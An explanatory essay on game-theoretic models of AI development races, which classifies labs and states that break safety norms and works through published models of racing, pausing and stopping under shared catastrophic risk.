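# Modeling norm-violating actors in analyses of AI development races

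## Who counts as a norm-violating actor?

In an AI race, companies or states try to build more capable AI systems before their rivals do, and taking care slows them down. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) models this trade-off as a two-player game. A safe move costs 1 and advances the player one step, an unsafe move avoids that cost and advances the player one and a half steps, and the final prize is worth 100. In a real race, a disaster at one lab could also ruin all the others. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, includes this shared danger in a model where each lab gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the risk that its speed adds.

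Analysts model the race because they can't rerun the real one under different rules. In a model, they can change one assumption and keep the rest. In Gan's model, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a shared limit on research effort, they take 69 months. Several of the inputs come from an illustrative scenario, so the gap between those figures deserves more attention than either figure alone. The model also assumes that every lab responds to incentives, and its forecast of a limit's effect is only as reliable as that assumption.

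### Players, payoffs and rationality

Game theory studies situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes a game in terms of players, strategies and payoffs. The players in an AI race are laboratories, companies or governments. A strategy specifies what a player will do at every point where it has to choose. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome. It can reflect money, winning or guilt, so two labs can have quite different payoffs from the same events.

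Suppose two labs can each slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. Each lab gets more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 when they could have had 2. This is the prisoners' dilemma, and mutual racing is its Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither lab can gain by changing only its own choice.

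If a lab racing alone instead gets only 1, and the other payoffs stay the same, the game becomes a stag hunt, named after a story in which two hunters can catch a deer only by working together. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, but so is mutual restraint, and each lab's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with an exchange from January 2026, when an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so," and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed. This sounds like a stag hunt, and the paper's model has that pattern when the risk of disaster is high relative to the profits. A firm then wants to stop if and only if its rival stops as well. When the risk is low, a firm keeps developing regardless of what its rival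 does.

In this literature, an actor is rational if it consistently pursues its own goals given its beliefs. Its goals need not be decent, its beliefs need not be true, and it need not follow rules. A lab that races because it believes disaster is impossible is rational by this definition.

### Breaking a norm is not the same as being irrational

A norm-violating actor is a laboratory, company, state or group that breaks a rule, commitment or safety practice that others in the race expect it to keep. This definition is based on conduct rather than motives, and many violators are rational. Conversely, a lab may keep up a safety practice out of habit even when dropping it would better serve its goals.

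A norm may cover only a narrow part of what a developer does, as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence shows. Five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it in late September 2026. By Gan's account, it commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits, sets no penalties and does not address how fast they develop. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes part of the terms as "police yourselves". A signatory would violate the norm by skipping an audit but not by doubling its research speed, however much that alarmed the others. Because the accord sets no penalty for skipping an audit, a lab that skipped one might still be reasoning soundly.

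### The price of a shortcut

The usual way to analyse such a choice comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence when its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Offenders, on this view, have the same basic motivation as everyone else and differ in their benefits and costs. Becker wrote the expected utility of an offence as

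EU = p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y)

Here Y is the gain from the offence, p the probability of conviction, f the punishment expressed in money, and U the value the actor puts on each outcome. For a risk-neutral actor, U is just the amount of money, and the formula reduces to Y − p · f, the gain minus the expected penalty.

A hypothetical lab can gain 10 by skipping a required safety test. The fine is 50, and inspectors detect the violation with probability 0.3, so the expected penalty is 15. Skipping the test would lose the lab 5 on average, so it runs the test. It would skip the test if the chance of detection fell below 0.2 or the gain rose above 15.

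A lab that decides this way is a calculating violator, which breaks a rule only when the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. The suitable remedy is penalties, backed by inspections that make them likely. Whether to strengthen the penalties or the inspections depends on the lab's attitude to risk. Halving the chance of detection and doubling the fine leaves the expected penalty at 15, but Becker showed that a risk-seeking actor responds more to the probability, and a cautious one more to the size of the fine. The estimates Becker cites, from American state data on seven felonies, usually found that probability had the larger effect. It is unclear whether the same holds for AI companies.

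Suppose instead that the lab believes detection has probability 0.1. It now expects a penalty of 5 and skips the test. This lab is a misinformed violator, one that would comply if its beliefs about rivals, risks or detection were correct. Skipping the test still loses it 5 on average, so the violation is a mistake by its own standards. The inexpensive remedy is to publish the inspectors' record, which would correct the lab's belief. A fine above 100 would also work, but it would more than double the punishment to make up for a wrong belief.

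Mistaken beliefs about rivals may matter more in a race than mistaken beliefs about inspectors. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that one obstacle to slowing down is that each firm may expect a rival to press ahead if it holds back. In a stag hunt, that belief alone is enough to make a lab race even if it is willing to slow down. Correcting the belief when it is mistaken requires verification, meaning inspection or monitoring that shows whether the rival is keeping its side of the agreement.

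A third lab has accurate beliefs but values winning so highly that the shortcut is worth 100 to it. It knowingly violates the norm because the expected penalty is only 15. Even certain detection would not stop it, since it would still gain 50 after paying the fine of 50. This violator with unusual aims pursues its goals consistently but values outcomes very differently from others, for example by accepting ruin for a chance of winning. A large enough fine could deter it, but at a detection rate of 0.3 the fine would have to exceed 333. If the company owns only 200, no fine can take more than that, so the expected penalty cannot exceed 60. A threat to something it values more than money might still work, such as shutting it out of the market it hopes to win. Otherwise, someone has to remove its means of violating the norm.

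It can be hard to tell whether an actor has unusual aims or bad information. A lab convinced that powerful AI is safe only under its own control may rank outcomes in an unusual way, or it may be wrong about its rivals. Evidence can change the lab's mind only in the second case.

The calculation can also fail because nobody makes it. Suppose the lab's leaders would weigh 10 against 15 and run the test, but its managers skip the test and hide the fact. A manager who gets a bonus for meeting the deadline and pays no part of the fine gains by skipping the test, so the fine does not affect the decision. This lab is a disordered organisation, an actor whose leaders cannot get its parts to carry out decisions, or do not find out what those parts are doing. Research on corporate offenders draws finer distinctions. Such an organisation needs internal reform, with reporting lines that managers cannot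 block and consequences for the person who made the choice. Small Wars Journal's *Is the United States Drifting Toward Rogue State Perception?* (2026) distinguishes the rogue state from the failed state, which lacks the institutional capacity to exercise authority within its own borders. The failed state is the rough counterpart of a disordered lab, even if the lab's rivals regard it as rogue.

The last kind of actor is the never-stopping type, a modeled player that keeps racing whatever the incentives. Economists call it a "crazy type", and Fudenberg and Koh borrow it from 1982 work by David Kreps and Robert Wilson. No fine would deter it, however likely detection is. It can be stopped only by removing its means to race, which in AI would be chips, electricity, data centres or skilled staff. Becker's framework also covers this approach, since a prison sentence reduces offences at least for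 a time by preventing the prisoner from committing them.

The following example shows how raising the fine tenfold without first making a diagnosis would affect each lab if nothing else changed.

| Kind of actor | What it compares at a fine of 50 | Choice | Choice at a fine of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating violator | gain of 10, expected penalty of 15 | complies | complies |
| Misinformed violator | gain of 10, believed penalty of 5 | violates | complies |
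| Violator with unusual aims | gain of 100, expected penalty of 15 | violates | complies, if it can pay |
| Disordered organisation | nothing, since its leaders never hear of the shortcut | violates | violates |
| Never-stopping type | nothing that affects its choice | violates | violates |

The larger fine works well in theory, but this assumes that the chance of punishment stays at 0.3. Becker notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe, which could lower that chance. If the chance fell to 0.01, the expected penalty would drop to 5, and even the calculating lab would skip the test.

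Removing the means to race, by contrast, works on all five, because a lab without chips cannot race, whatever its reasons. But it takes far more force than a fine, and it is just as harsh on a lab that would have complied after reading the inspectors' record.

### Disguises and labels

An outsider sees only that the lab skipped a test. That fits every row of the table except the first, and it would fit the first too if the gain were 20. The lab's reaction to a change in enforcement is better evidence, but it comes late, and the lab may have reasons to mislead. For example, a company that skipped the test as a deliberate calculation has good reason to blame a few managers.

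A rational actor may also pretend to be the never-stopping type. If a regulator believes that no fine will ever move a lab, it may stop imposing fines. A rival that believes the lab will never stop may give way. But pretending is risky. A convinced regulator may go after the lab's chips instead, and a convinced rival may decide that restraint is pointless and race harder.

Rivals also apply these descriptions to each other, often loosely. *Rebels without a conscience* (Homolar, 2011) traces how American policymakers came to group certain adversaries as "rogue states". Officials considered these "norm deviants" especially dangerous because they believed that appeals to accepted standards could not influence such states. This belief conflates breaking norms with being unresponsive to them. Ronald Reagan's 1985 list of terrorist states left out Iraq, which the United States was then supporting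 in its war against Iran. Five years later, after invading Kuwait, Iraq was the leading example of a renegade regime. Homolar grants that such states may pose a real threat, but attributes the label's prominence to bargaining over American defence policy after the Cold War.

"Irrational" has a similar history. In a podcast about the book *How States Think*, Goldsmith, Mearsheimer and Rosato (2023) discuss American leaders' habit of calling their fiercest adversaries crazy or delusional, a charge the book finds is often wrong. *How States Think* (Mearsheimer and Rosato, 2023) concludes that most states are rational most of the time. Its test of rationality is stricter than the game theorist's in one respect, since it requires a decision to rest on a credible theory and real deliberation. A government acting consistently on a wild belief could pass the game theorist's test and fail this one.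 Neither test judges a state's goals, and the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* notes that the book assesses how a state decides, rather than what it wants or how things turn out. Whether the book's conclusion holds for states that broke arms agreements is a separate question. For AI, the conclusion is at least a reason to be suspicious when one lab calls another reckless, because the accusation also gives the accuser an excuse for its own speed.

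The norm itself may be in dispute. In September 2026 Amodei called for pacing, which means slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. Other heads of American AI companies voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to back the tools pacing would need. Fudenberg and Koh also report critics' warning that government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms. The signatories would see a newcomer that refuses to slow down as breaking a safety norm, while the critics would see it as declining to join a cartel. The definition used here counts the newcomer as a violator once the other actors expect it to comply, whether or not they are right to expect that. A penalty might still bring such a lab into line, but if the lab objects that the rule favours incumbents, rewriting the rule may work better than raising the penalty.

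## What do standard models of an AI race assume about the racers?

Nearly all formal models of an AI race assume that each racer works out which choice serves it best and then makes that choice. The models differ in who the racers are, what they want and how much they know. The racers choose between care and speed. Few models include an explicit rule for racers to break, so in effect a racer violates a norm when it takes less care than the others expected.

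### Trading safety for speed

Many later papers start from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the losers' precautions.

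A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. With an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and with an enmity of 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The result depends on what the teams know about each other. Suppose first that every team knows every capability, and that the leading team is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to it, because that is now the chance that its AI works. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The leader can afford precautions up to the point where these two values are equal, which gives

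s = Δ / e

or s = 1 if the lead is at least as large as the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the winner's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The runner-up gets 0.2 whether it overtakes or stays behind, so it has no reason to cut further. If enmity rises to 1, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If it falls to 0.2, the winner takes every precaution.

All teams in the model have the same enmity, but the formula comes entirely from the runner-up's comparison. A leader with zero enmity would still have to cut its safety to 0.2 if the runner-up had an enmity of 1.

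Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know no capabilities, not even their own. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the chance of disaster is 42% when all capabilities are public, 33% when each team knows only its own, and zero when neither team knows any. The risk is highest when capabilities are public because a team that knows a rival is close behind has to cut its precautions, while a team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and weak teams seldom win.

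This ranking would be a problem for verification, since inspections can show rivals how close they are, but it isn't settled. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies states racing for a dangerous military technology under the same three conditions. According to Emery-Xu's summary, public information is less risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead makes victory much more likely. Even in the 2013 model, public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and capability matters little.

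Each team rationally maximises its expected utility, and the teams end up at a Nash equilibrium. The paper suggests that they could reach it gradually, with each team reducing its precautions a little in response to the others. It leaves out enmities above 1, which would describe a team that prefers a disaster to a rival's success. With full information, this omission matters less than one might expect, because at an enmity of 1 the runner-up has already dropped all its precautions.

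### Race or pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, replace the sliding scale of safety with a choice between two policies. Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each either pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every economically relevant field. Pausing means accepting a delay for the sake of safety, so a state that pauses can still win. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which is a catastrophe for both states, while a winner that paused has no such risk.

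The 15% is the modelers' own estimate. They base it on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a one-in-ten chance of disasters on this scale. The surveys don't yield 15% directly, so it is best to treat the figure as an assumption. Four other quantities vary:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead in computing power, research and economic weight.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
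- The cost of lost control, C, uses a scale on which a safe win is worth 1. If C is 5, a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how loosely the lead decides the winner. The paper describes it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, although in the formula one of the two states always wins.

When both states choose the same policy, the frontrunner wins with probability

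P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

When the uncertainty is 0.1, a state with a lead of 0.1 has a 73% chance of winning. If one state races while the other pauses, the racing state improves its position by 0.15 and takes on a risk of 0.15. A state that is 0.1 behind can therefore move 0.05 ahead, which raises its chance of winning from 27% to 62%.

Roussel and colleagues sort the possible results into four "worlds" according to which outcomes are stable. The examples below use their formulas with a winner's advantage of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1.

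| World | Lead | Cost of lost control | Stable outcome | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | 0.1 | 5 | both pause | 0 |
| Trust | 0.1 | 4 | both pause, or both race | 0 or 15% |
| Preemption | 0.1 | 2 | both race | 15% |
| Subversion | 0.2 | 2 | frontrunner pauses, laggard races | 6% |

The Trust example is again a stag hunt, in which each state will pause if it expects the other to. In the Preemption example, the frontrunner would also pause if the laggard did, but the laggard would race if the frontrunner paused, so the frontrunner races too.

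Subversion is the most relevant to norm violation. The laggard has a 12% chance of winning if it pauses and 38% if it races. After subtracting the expected loss from catastrophe, racing is worth 0.21 to the laggard, compared with 0.12 for pausing. The frontrunner could respond by racing, which would raise its own chance of winning from 62% to 88%, but the 15% risk of catastrophe would then apply whoever won. Pausing is worth 0.51 to the frontrunner and racing only 0.45, so it keeps pausing even though the laggard races.

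If the two states had agreed to pause, the laggard would be breaking the agreement by racing. Its aims and beliefs are not unusual, though. It fears catastrophe exactly as much as the frontrunner does and races only because it is behind. It is a calculating violator and would comply if the frontrunner's lead were different.

The paper treats each state as a single rational actor with an interest in its survival, prosperity and position in the world. It lists as a limitation that real policy results from many smaller contests inside a country, and gives the four-year American presidential cycle as an example. The model therefore doesn't cover a government that can't make its agencies carry out a pause.

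### The most reckless player sets the level

Both models so far give all racers the same attitude to catastrophe. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) drops that assumption. Each player decides how loosely to restrict a new technology. A looser restriction makes the technology stronger in the competition that follows, but also makes a catastrophe more likely. The catastrophe happens if any player crosses a threshold that nobody knows in advance, and it harms all of them.

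A catastrophe gives every player a payoff of −1, losing the race gives 0, and winning gives π, which can differ between players. For a player with π = 0.1, winning is a tenth as good as a catastrophe is bad. A player with π = 0.5 will accept much more danger for the same improvement in its chances of winning. I'll call the first player careful and the second reckless.

Polborn shows that in any pure-strategy equilibrium, where each player settles on one level of restriction instead of randomising, all players choose the same level. Suppose the careful player is stricter than the reckless one. Loosening its restrictions to match would improve its chance of winning without making a catastrophe more likely, because the danger depends only on the loosest player. So the careful player loosens its restrictions until they match the reckless player's.

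How loose that common level is depends on the player with the highest π, since it has the most to gain from going further. With two players, and a danger that grows in proportion to looseness, the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is

1 / (1 + 4(1 + π/2) / (απ))

Here π is the more reckless player's, and α measures how strongly the competition favours the stronger technology. If α is 3 and both players have π = 0.1, the chance of catastrophe is 6.7%. If one player's π rises to 0.5, the chance rises to 23%. The careful player's expected payoff then drops from −0.02 to −0.19, even though its own values haven't changed. Both players would have got 0 if nobody had developed the technology.

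In this situation, a careful lab that tightens its own restrictions reduces its chance of winning without making anyone safer. A policy has an effect only if it reaches the most reckless player, in which case it changes everyone's conduct. For example, a penalty that lowered the reckless player's π to 0.1 would bring both players back to 6.7%.

The reckless player has unusual aims by its rival's standards, but it still calculates, and it stops at 23% because the next small gain in its chance of winning isn't worth the added danger. A worse equilibrium, in which everyone drops all restrictions, also exists whatever the players' values are. Polborn concentrates on the safest equilibrium, following an earlier argument that players would naturally coordinate on it.

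The exact match between players depends on the assumption that loosening requires no investment. Polborn grants that if a stronger technology requires costly investment, a player that cares much less about winning may stay behind. The result therefore seems more plausible for lifting restrictions on a finished AI system, which takes little investment, than for training a more powerful one.

### When does fear of catastrophe stop a race?

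In the RAND report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model a race between two countries. Each makes a single choice between a baseline and an accelerated path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The first country to reach AGI receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If either accelerates, this lowers both countries' payoffs by c. A country on the baseline path has a probability x, below one half, of beating a rival that accelerates. Accelerating while the rival stays on the baseline path therefore raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting c.

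Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so this gain is 2. If c is 1, each country accelerates whatever the other does, which is a prisoners' dilemma. If c is 3, each prefers the baseline path as long as the other takes it too. In a repeated version, each country can also deter the other from accelerating by threatening to accelerate permanently after a single breach. That threat works only on a country that notices it and cares about what it would lose.

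The report assumes that both countries see the same benefits and risks, and it lists differing payoffs and perceptions as topics for future work. A footnote points to Thomas Schelling's 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict* for readers interested in players who may not be rational.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more open about this assumption. They say that they assume, rather than argue, that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They criticize the case for an American race to superintelligence, which rests on the same assumptions. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing towards it invites a preemptive attack. Losing control of it would also be disastrous for the state that built it. Informed states should therefore prefer mutual restraint, and would break an agreement only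 if they believed the other side was breaking it.

This is an effective answer to advocates of racing because it uses their own premises to argue against them, but it is weaker as a forecast. If a state breaks an agreement only out of distrust, good verification is enough to preserve the agreement. But verification would do little to restrain a government that would gamble its survival on winning, since inspectors would only confirm that its rival had stopped.

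Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion with players who are just as rational. Suppose that deploying AGI costs 10 and has an even chance of going well. The first to deploy then wins a prize of 60, while a failure costs both players 100. Deploying first is worth

0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 100 − 10 = −30

Letting the rival deploy first is worth −50, because the player runs the same risk with no chance of the prize. The player therefore deploys, even though it expects to lose by doing so. With these numbers, a player prefers to deploy first when the prize is above 20, but expects to gain from deploying only when the prize is above 120. Tan calls the range between these limits the "suicide region". If the loss from a catastrophe doubles to 200, the lower limit stays at 20 and the upper limit rises to 220, so a worse catastrophe makes the region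 larger.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) similarly find that firms in their model race when the market exceeds a critical size, even though achieving AGI has negative expected value.

A worse catastrophe makes restraint easier in Abraham and colleagues' RAND model but doesn't deter anyone in Tan's, because the models differ in what happens if a player holds back. In the RAND model, both countries can choose the safer path, and doing so removes the extra danger. Tan models a race already under way, in which the rival will deploy if the player doesn't. The harm from a catastrophe then counts equally against deploying and holding back, so it doesn't affect the player's choice. Fear of catastrophe restrains a racer only if the racer thinks holding back would make the catastrophe less likely.

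Tan also considers a player that believes its own precautions are better than its rival's. If the cost of catastrophe is still 100, and the player gives itself a 50% chance of success and its rival 40%, deploying first appears to prevent an expected loss of 10. That covers the entire cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even for a tiny prize. If it has overrated its own safety work, it is a misinformed violator, and a greater fear of catastrophe will make it act sooner.

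### What if one state fears catastrophe less?

Standard models of an AI race include many actions that an agreement would forbid. Teams cut precautions, laggards exploit a rival's pause, and players deploy systems that they expect to do harm. But these actors all choose by comparing payoffs, so a large enough change in payoffs always changes what they do.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses this property to test a policy. Under a windfall clause, firms promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits from AI. In the earlier race, the leader is 0.2 ahead, enmity is 0.5 and the winner's safety is 0.4. If the winner must give away half its prize, and the firms value donated money at 60% of money they keep, losing becomes less painful, which has the same effect as lowering enmity to about 0.31. This change to the prize raises the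 winner's safety to 0.64 and cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 36%, without any change in the firms' characters.

The pause model of Roussel and colleagues shows how much can depend on one racer's values. They give both states the same cost of losing control, and leave differing beliefs about that cost to later work. In their Safe Harmony example, with a lead of 0.1 and a cost of 5, a mutual pause is the only stable outcome and there is no risk of catastrophe. The example can be varied so that the laggard puts the cost at 2 and everything else stays the same.

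For the laggard, pausing is still worth 0.27, but racing is now worth 0.34, so it races. The frontrunner still puts the cost at 5 and continues to pause. Safe Harmony has become Subversion, with a 9% chance of catastrophe. If the frontrunner had put the cost at 4, it would have raced too, and the chance would have been 15%.

This matters for the paper's main argument that a moratorium is becoming more realistic because the perceived harm from losing control is rising. Its evidence includes open letters from researchers, polls of Americans, an American executive order and declarations from international summits. This evidence may show that fear of catastrophe is growing overall. But in the example, the two states' estimates average 3.5, which would sustain a mutual pause if both states held it. The pause fails because the laggard's own estimate is below 2.79, the point at which it would switch.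 An American poll can't show whether another government's estimate is above that point.

The laggard is still easy to influence. It gains only 0.07 by racing, so an expected penalty slightly larger than that would make it pause, as would a guarantee that the loser receives about a fifth of the value of winning. More uncertainty would also be enough. If σ doubled to 0.2, the switching point would fall to 1.19, and a laggard that put the cost at 2 would pause without any penalty.

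All three remedies work because the laggard compares 0.34 with 0.27. A disordered organisation or a never-stopping type makes no such comparison.

### The case for simple models

The modelers know their models leave things out. Armstrong and colleagues mention that teams could have different enmities or only a vague idea of each other's capabilities, but consider the simple version "enough to gain useful insights". Bova and colleagues argue that because the model is so simple, a wide family of similar models may share its main conclusions. They also point out that the danger extends beyond perfectly rational players, since firms that learn from one another in evolutionary models often ignore safety norms too.

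Roussel and colleagues warn that each added complication can make a model harder to understand and narrow the range of cases it applies to. Abraham and colleagues say that having few parameters lets policymakers separate the dangers of the technology itself from those that come from incentives, which cooperation might remove.

This is a good defence of conclusions about the direction of an effect. It is hard to think of a sensible model in which greater hostility between racers makes them more careful, and the finding that a smaller winner's advantage favours restraint doesn't depend on the exact numbers. The defence is weaker for the claim that a particular agreement would be stable, because a model that gives both states the same fear of catastrophe leaves out the difference that could break the agreement.

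Still, simplicity makes that kind of weakness easy to find. Changing one number was enough to make the mutual pause fail, and the published formulas show why. In a model with thirty parameters, it would be much harder to tell which of them caused the result.

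## What happens if one racer might never stop?

Unlike the racers in the models so far, a never-stopping type would not change course however much the payoffs changed, and its rivals may be unable to recognise it in advance. Economists analyse this kind of doubt with a method from the early 1980s, which they first used to explain price wars.

### How a small doubt changes everyone's behaviour

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) starts from a puzzle that the economist Reinhard Selten posed about a chain store with a monopoly in many towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a shop. If the rival stays out, the chain earns 2 and the rival earns 0. If the rival enters, the chain can share the market, in which case it earns 0 and the rival earns 0.5, or start a price war, in which case it loses 1 and the rival loses 0.5.

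If everyone is rational and everyone knows it, all the rivals enter and the chain never fights, even though fighting the first few entrants to scare off the rest seems sensible. In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to scare off, so it will share the market. The rival in the town before that knows a price war would not affect the last town, so it enters, expecting the chain to share. The same argument applies to every earlier town.

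Kreps and Wilson changed one assumption by having the chain's rivals think there is a small chance, say one in a thousand, that it enjoys price wars. If an ordinary chain shares a market even once, it proves that it doesn't enjoy price wars, and every later rival will enter. So while many towns remain, an ordinary chain will also fight, because a loss of 1 now protects an income of 2 in each later town.

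Such a small doubt is enough to deter rivals because of how they learn. With these payoffs, a rival gains from entering only if the chance of a price war is below one half. If a price war happens when its chance was below one half, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability that the chain enjoys fighting. That probability starts at one in a thousand, so it can double only about ten times before it reaches certainty. While more than ten towns remain, the rivals stay out and the chain doesn't have to fight anyone.

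Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, found the same pattern independently. In their model, rivals suspect that the chain might follow a fixed rule, such as always fighting. Suppose every rival could earn at least 75% as much elsewhere as it would from entering without a fight. If the rivals think there is about a one in a thousand chance that the chain always fights, at most four of them will ever challenge a chain that does, however many markets it has. If they think the chance is one in a billion, at most fourteen will.

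Milgrom and Roberts give several reasons a firm might behave like this. It may have committed itself in advance, or it may be playing a larger game that its rivals can't see. Many people with different aims and information may make its decisions, or it may be wrong about how its rivals will respond. A disordered organisation or a misinformed violator could therefore look from outside like a type that never stops.

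Kreps and Wilson suspected that an analyst using their method could get almost any result by choosing the right small doubt about a player, and they saw nothing in game theory that would help with the choice. Models of AI races have the same problem. Assuming that a rival might never stop leads to different advice from assuming that it might always stop when asked, so analysts need evidence about real labs and governments to choose between the two assumptions.

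### Why two rational firms stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh apply the method to two firms that develop a dangerous technology. Each firm advances at the same constant speed until it stops for good. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own technology improves and shrinks at rate β as its rival's improves. Each firm discounts future profits at rate r. While either firm is still developing, disaster strikes at hazard rate λ, which depends only on the leader's technology. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over, and each keeps earning from the technology it has.

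Suppose first that each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and that their rationality is common knowledge, meaning that each firm is rational, knows that the other is, knows that the other knows this, and so on. If its rival has stopped, a firm that continues increases its profit at rate α but risks losing everything at rate λ. It therefore stops once λ is at least α.

Now suppose both firms are still racing when the hazard reaches α. If one stops, its rival sees this and is then in the position just described, so it stops too. Either firm can therefore end the race by stopping. Continuing alongside an active rival is even worse than continuing alone, because the rival's progress reduces the firm's profit, so neither firm races past this point.

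This guarantees that the firms eventually stop, but a disaster may happen first. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at rate 0.4, with α at 0.5 and β at 0.25. Applying the paper's formulas to these values gives a stopping time of 2.3 units and a 53% chance of a disaster by then. If the firms could commit to a joint stopping date, they would choose 0.56 units, when the chance is 12%. They would stop earlier because when both firms progress, each one's profit grows only at rate α − β, or 0.25.

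The guarantee also depends on each firm seeing the other stop. Fudenberg and Koh relax this assumption by having a firm learn that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. The delay averages 1/ω, where ω is the detection rate, their measure of transparency. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses ground and is still exposed to disaster. If detection is slow enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, even when each firm knows the other is rational.

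With a constant hazard above α, this happens when ω is at most rα / (λ − α + β). Fudenberg and Koh set r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25 for most of their illustrations, which makes the limit 1/15. The average delay would have to be at least 15 units of time, although a race with this hazard ends in disaster after one unit on average. So in this example, two firms that trust each other's rationality can manage with very poor monitoring.

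### How much trust does stopping require?

Fudenberg and Koh then drop the assumption that the firms are known to be rational. Each firm, independently of the other, is rational with probability p and otherwise never stops. They measure trust by the odds p / (1 − p), but this section uses p because it is easier to read. The hazard is constant and greater than α, so two firms that trusted each other would stop immediately.

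A rational firm has to compare five possible outcomes. The values below, calculated from the paper's formulas for ω = 0.5, are multiples of the firm's current rate of profit.

| What happens | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms race forever | V_R = 1 / (r + λ − α + β) | 1.18 |
| The firm stops and its rival never does | V_S(0) = 1 / (r + λ + β) | 0.74 |
| The firm stops first and a rational rival stops on noticing | V_S(ω) = V_S(0) + ω[1/r − V_S(0)] / (ω + r + λ + β) | 3.24 |
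| The rival has stopped and the firm races on until it notices | V_W(ω) = (r + ω) / [r(ω + r + λ − α)] | 5.45 |
| Both stop now | 1/r | 10 |

If a firm stops but its rival never does, the firm gets a payoff of 0.74, compared with 1.18 if it had kept racing. Stopping reduces the firm's profits but not the danger, because the rival keeps advancing the technology. A firm that wrongly trusts its rival to stop therefore loses 0.44 by stopping.

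Now consider a firm that thinks about stopping first, without knowing whether its rival will follow. It gains from doing so if

p · 3.24 + (1 − p) · 0.74 > 1.18

which requires p to be above 17.4%. In terms of odds, the threshold is [V_R − V_S(0)] / [V_S(ω) − V_R].

The firms could instead agree to stop on the same date. Each would then be tempted to race on until it had confirmed that the other had stopped. If the rival is rational, waiting to verify reduces the firm's payoff from 10 to 5.45, because the danger continues in the meantime. If the rival is a never-stopping type, waiting saves the firm 0.44. Keeping to the date is at least as good when

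p · (10 − 5.45) ≥ (1 − p) · (1.18 − 0.74)

or when p is at least 8.7%. The threshold in odds is [V_R − V_S(0)] / [1/r − V_W(ω)].

Fudenberg and Koh prove that these two thresholds divide trust into three zones:

- **Low trust, below 8.7%.** In every equilibrium, neither firm ever stops, and disaster is certain.
- **Medium trust, from 8.7% to 17.4%.** There is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop immediately and another in which nobody ever stops. Neither firm will go first, so a pause depends on a shared date that each expects the other to keep.
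- **High trust, above 17.4%.** Stopping together is still an equilibrium, and certain mutual racing no longer is. But two rational firms may still race forever with a probability of up to the square of the threshold odds divided by the actual odds. That limit is 24% when trust is 30%, and 4% when trust is 50%.

Two rational firms can fail to stop even when trust is high, because each would rather stop second. With the values above, a firm gets 5.45 if it is still racing when its rational rival stops, and 3.24 if it stops first. So each may hold out. But a rational firm that is holding out looks the same as one that will never stop, so the longer both keep racing, the less each trusts the other. Eventually, neither may think it worth stopping first.

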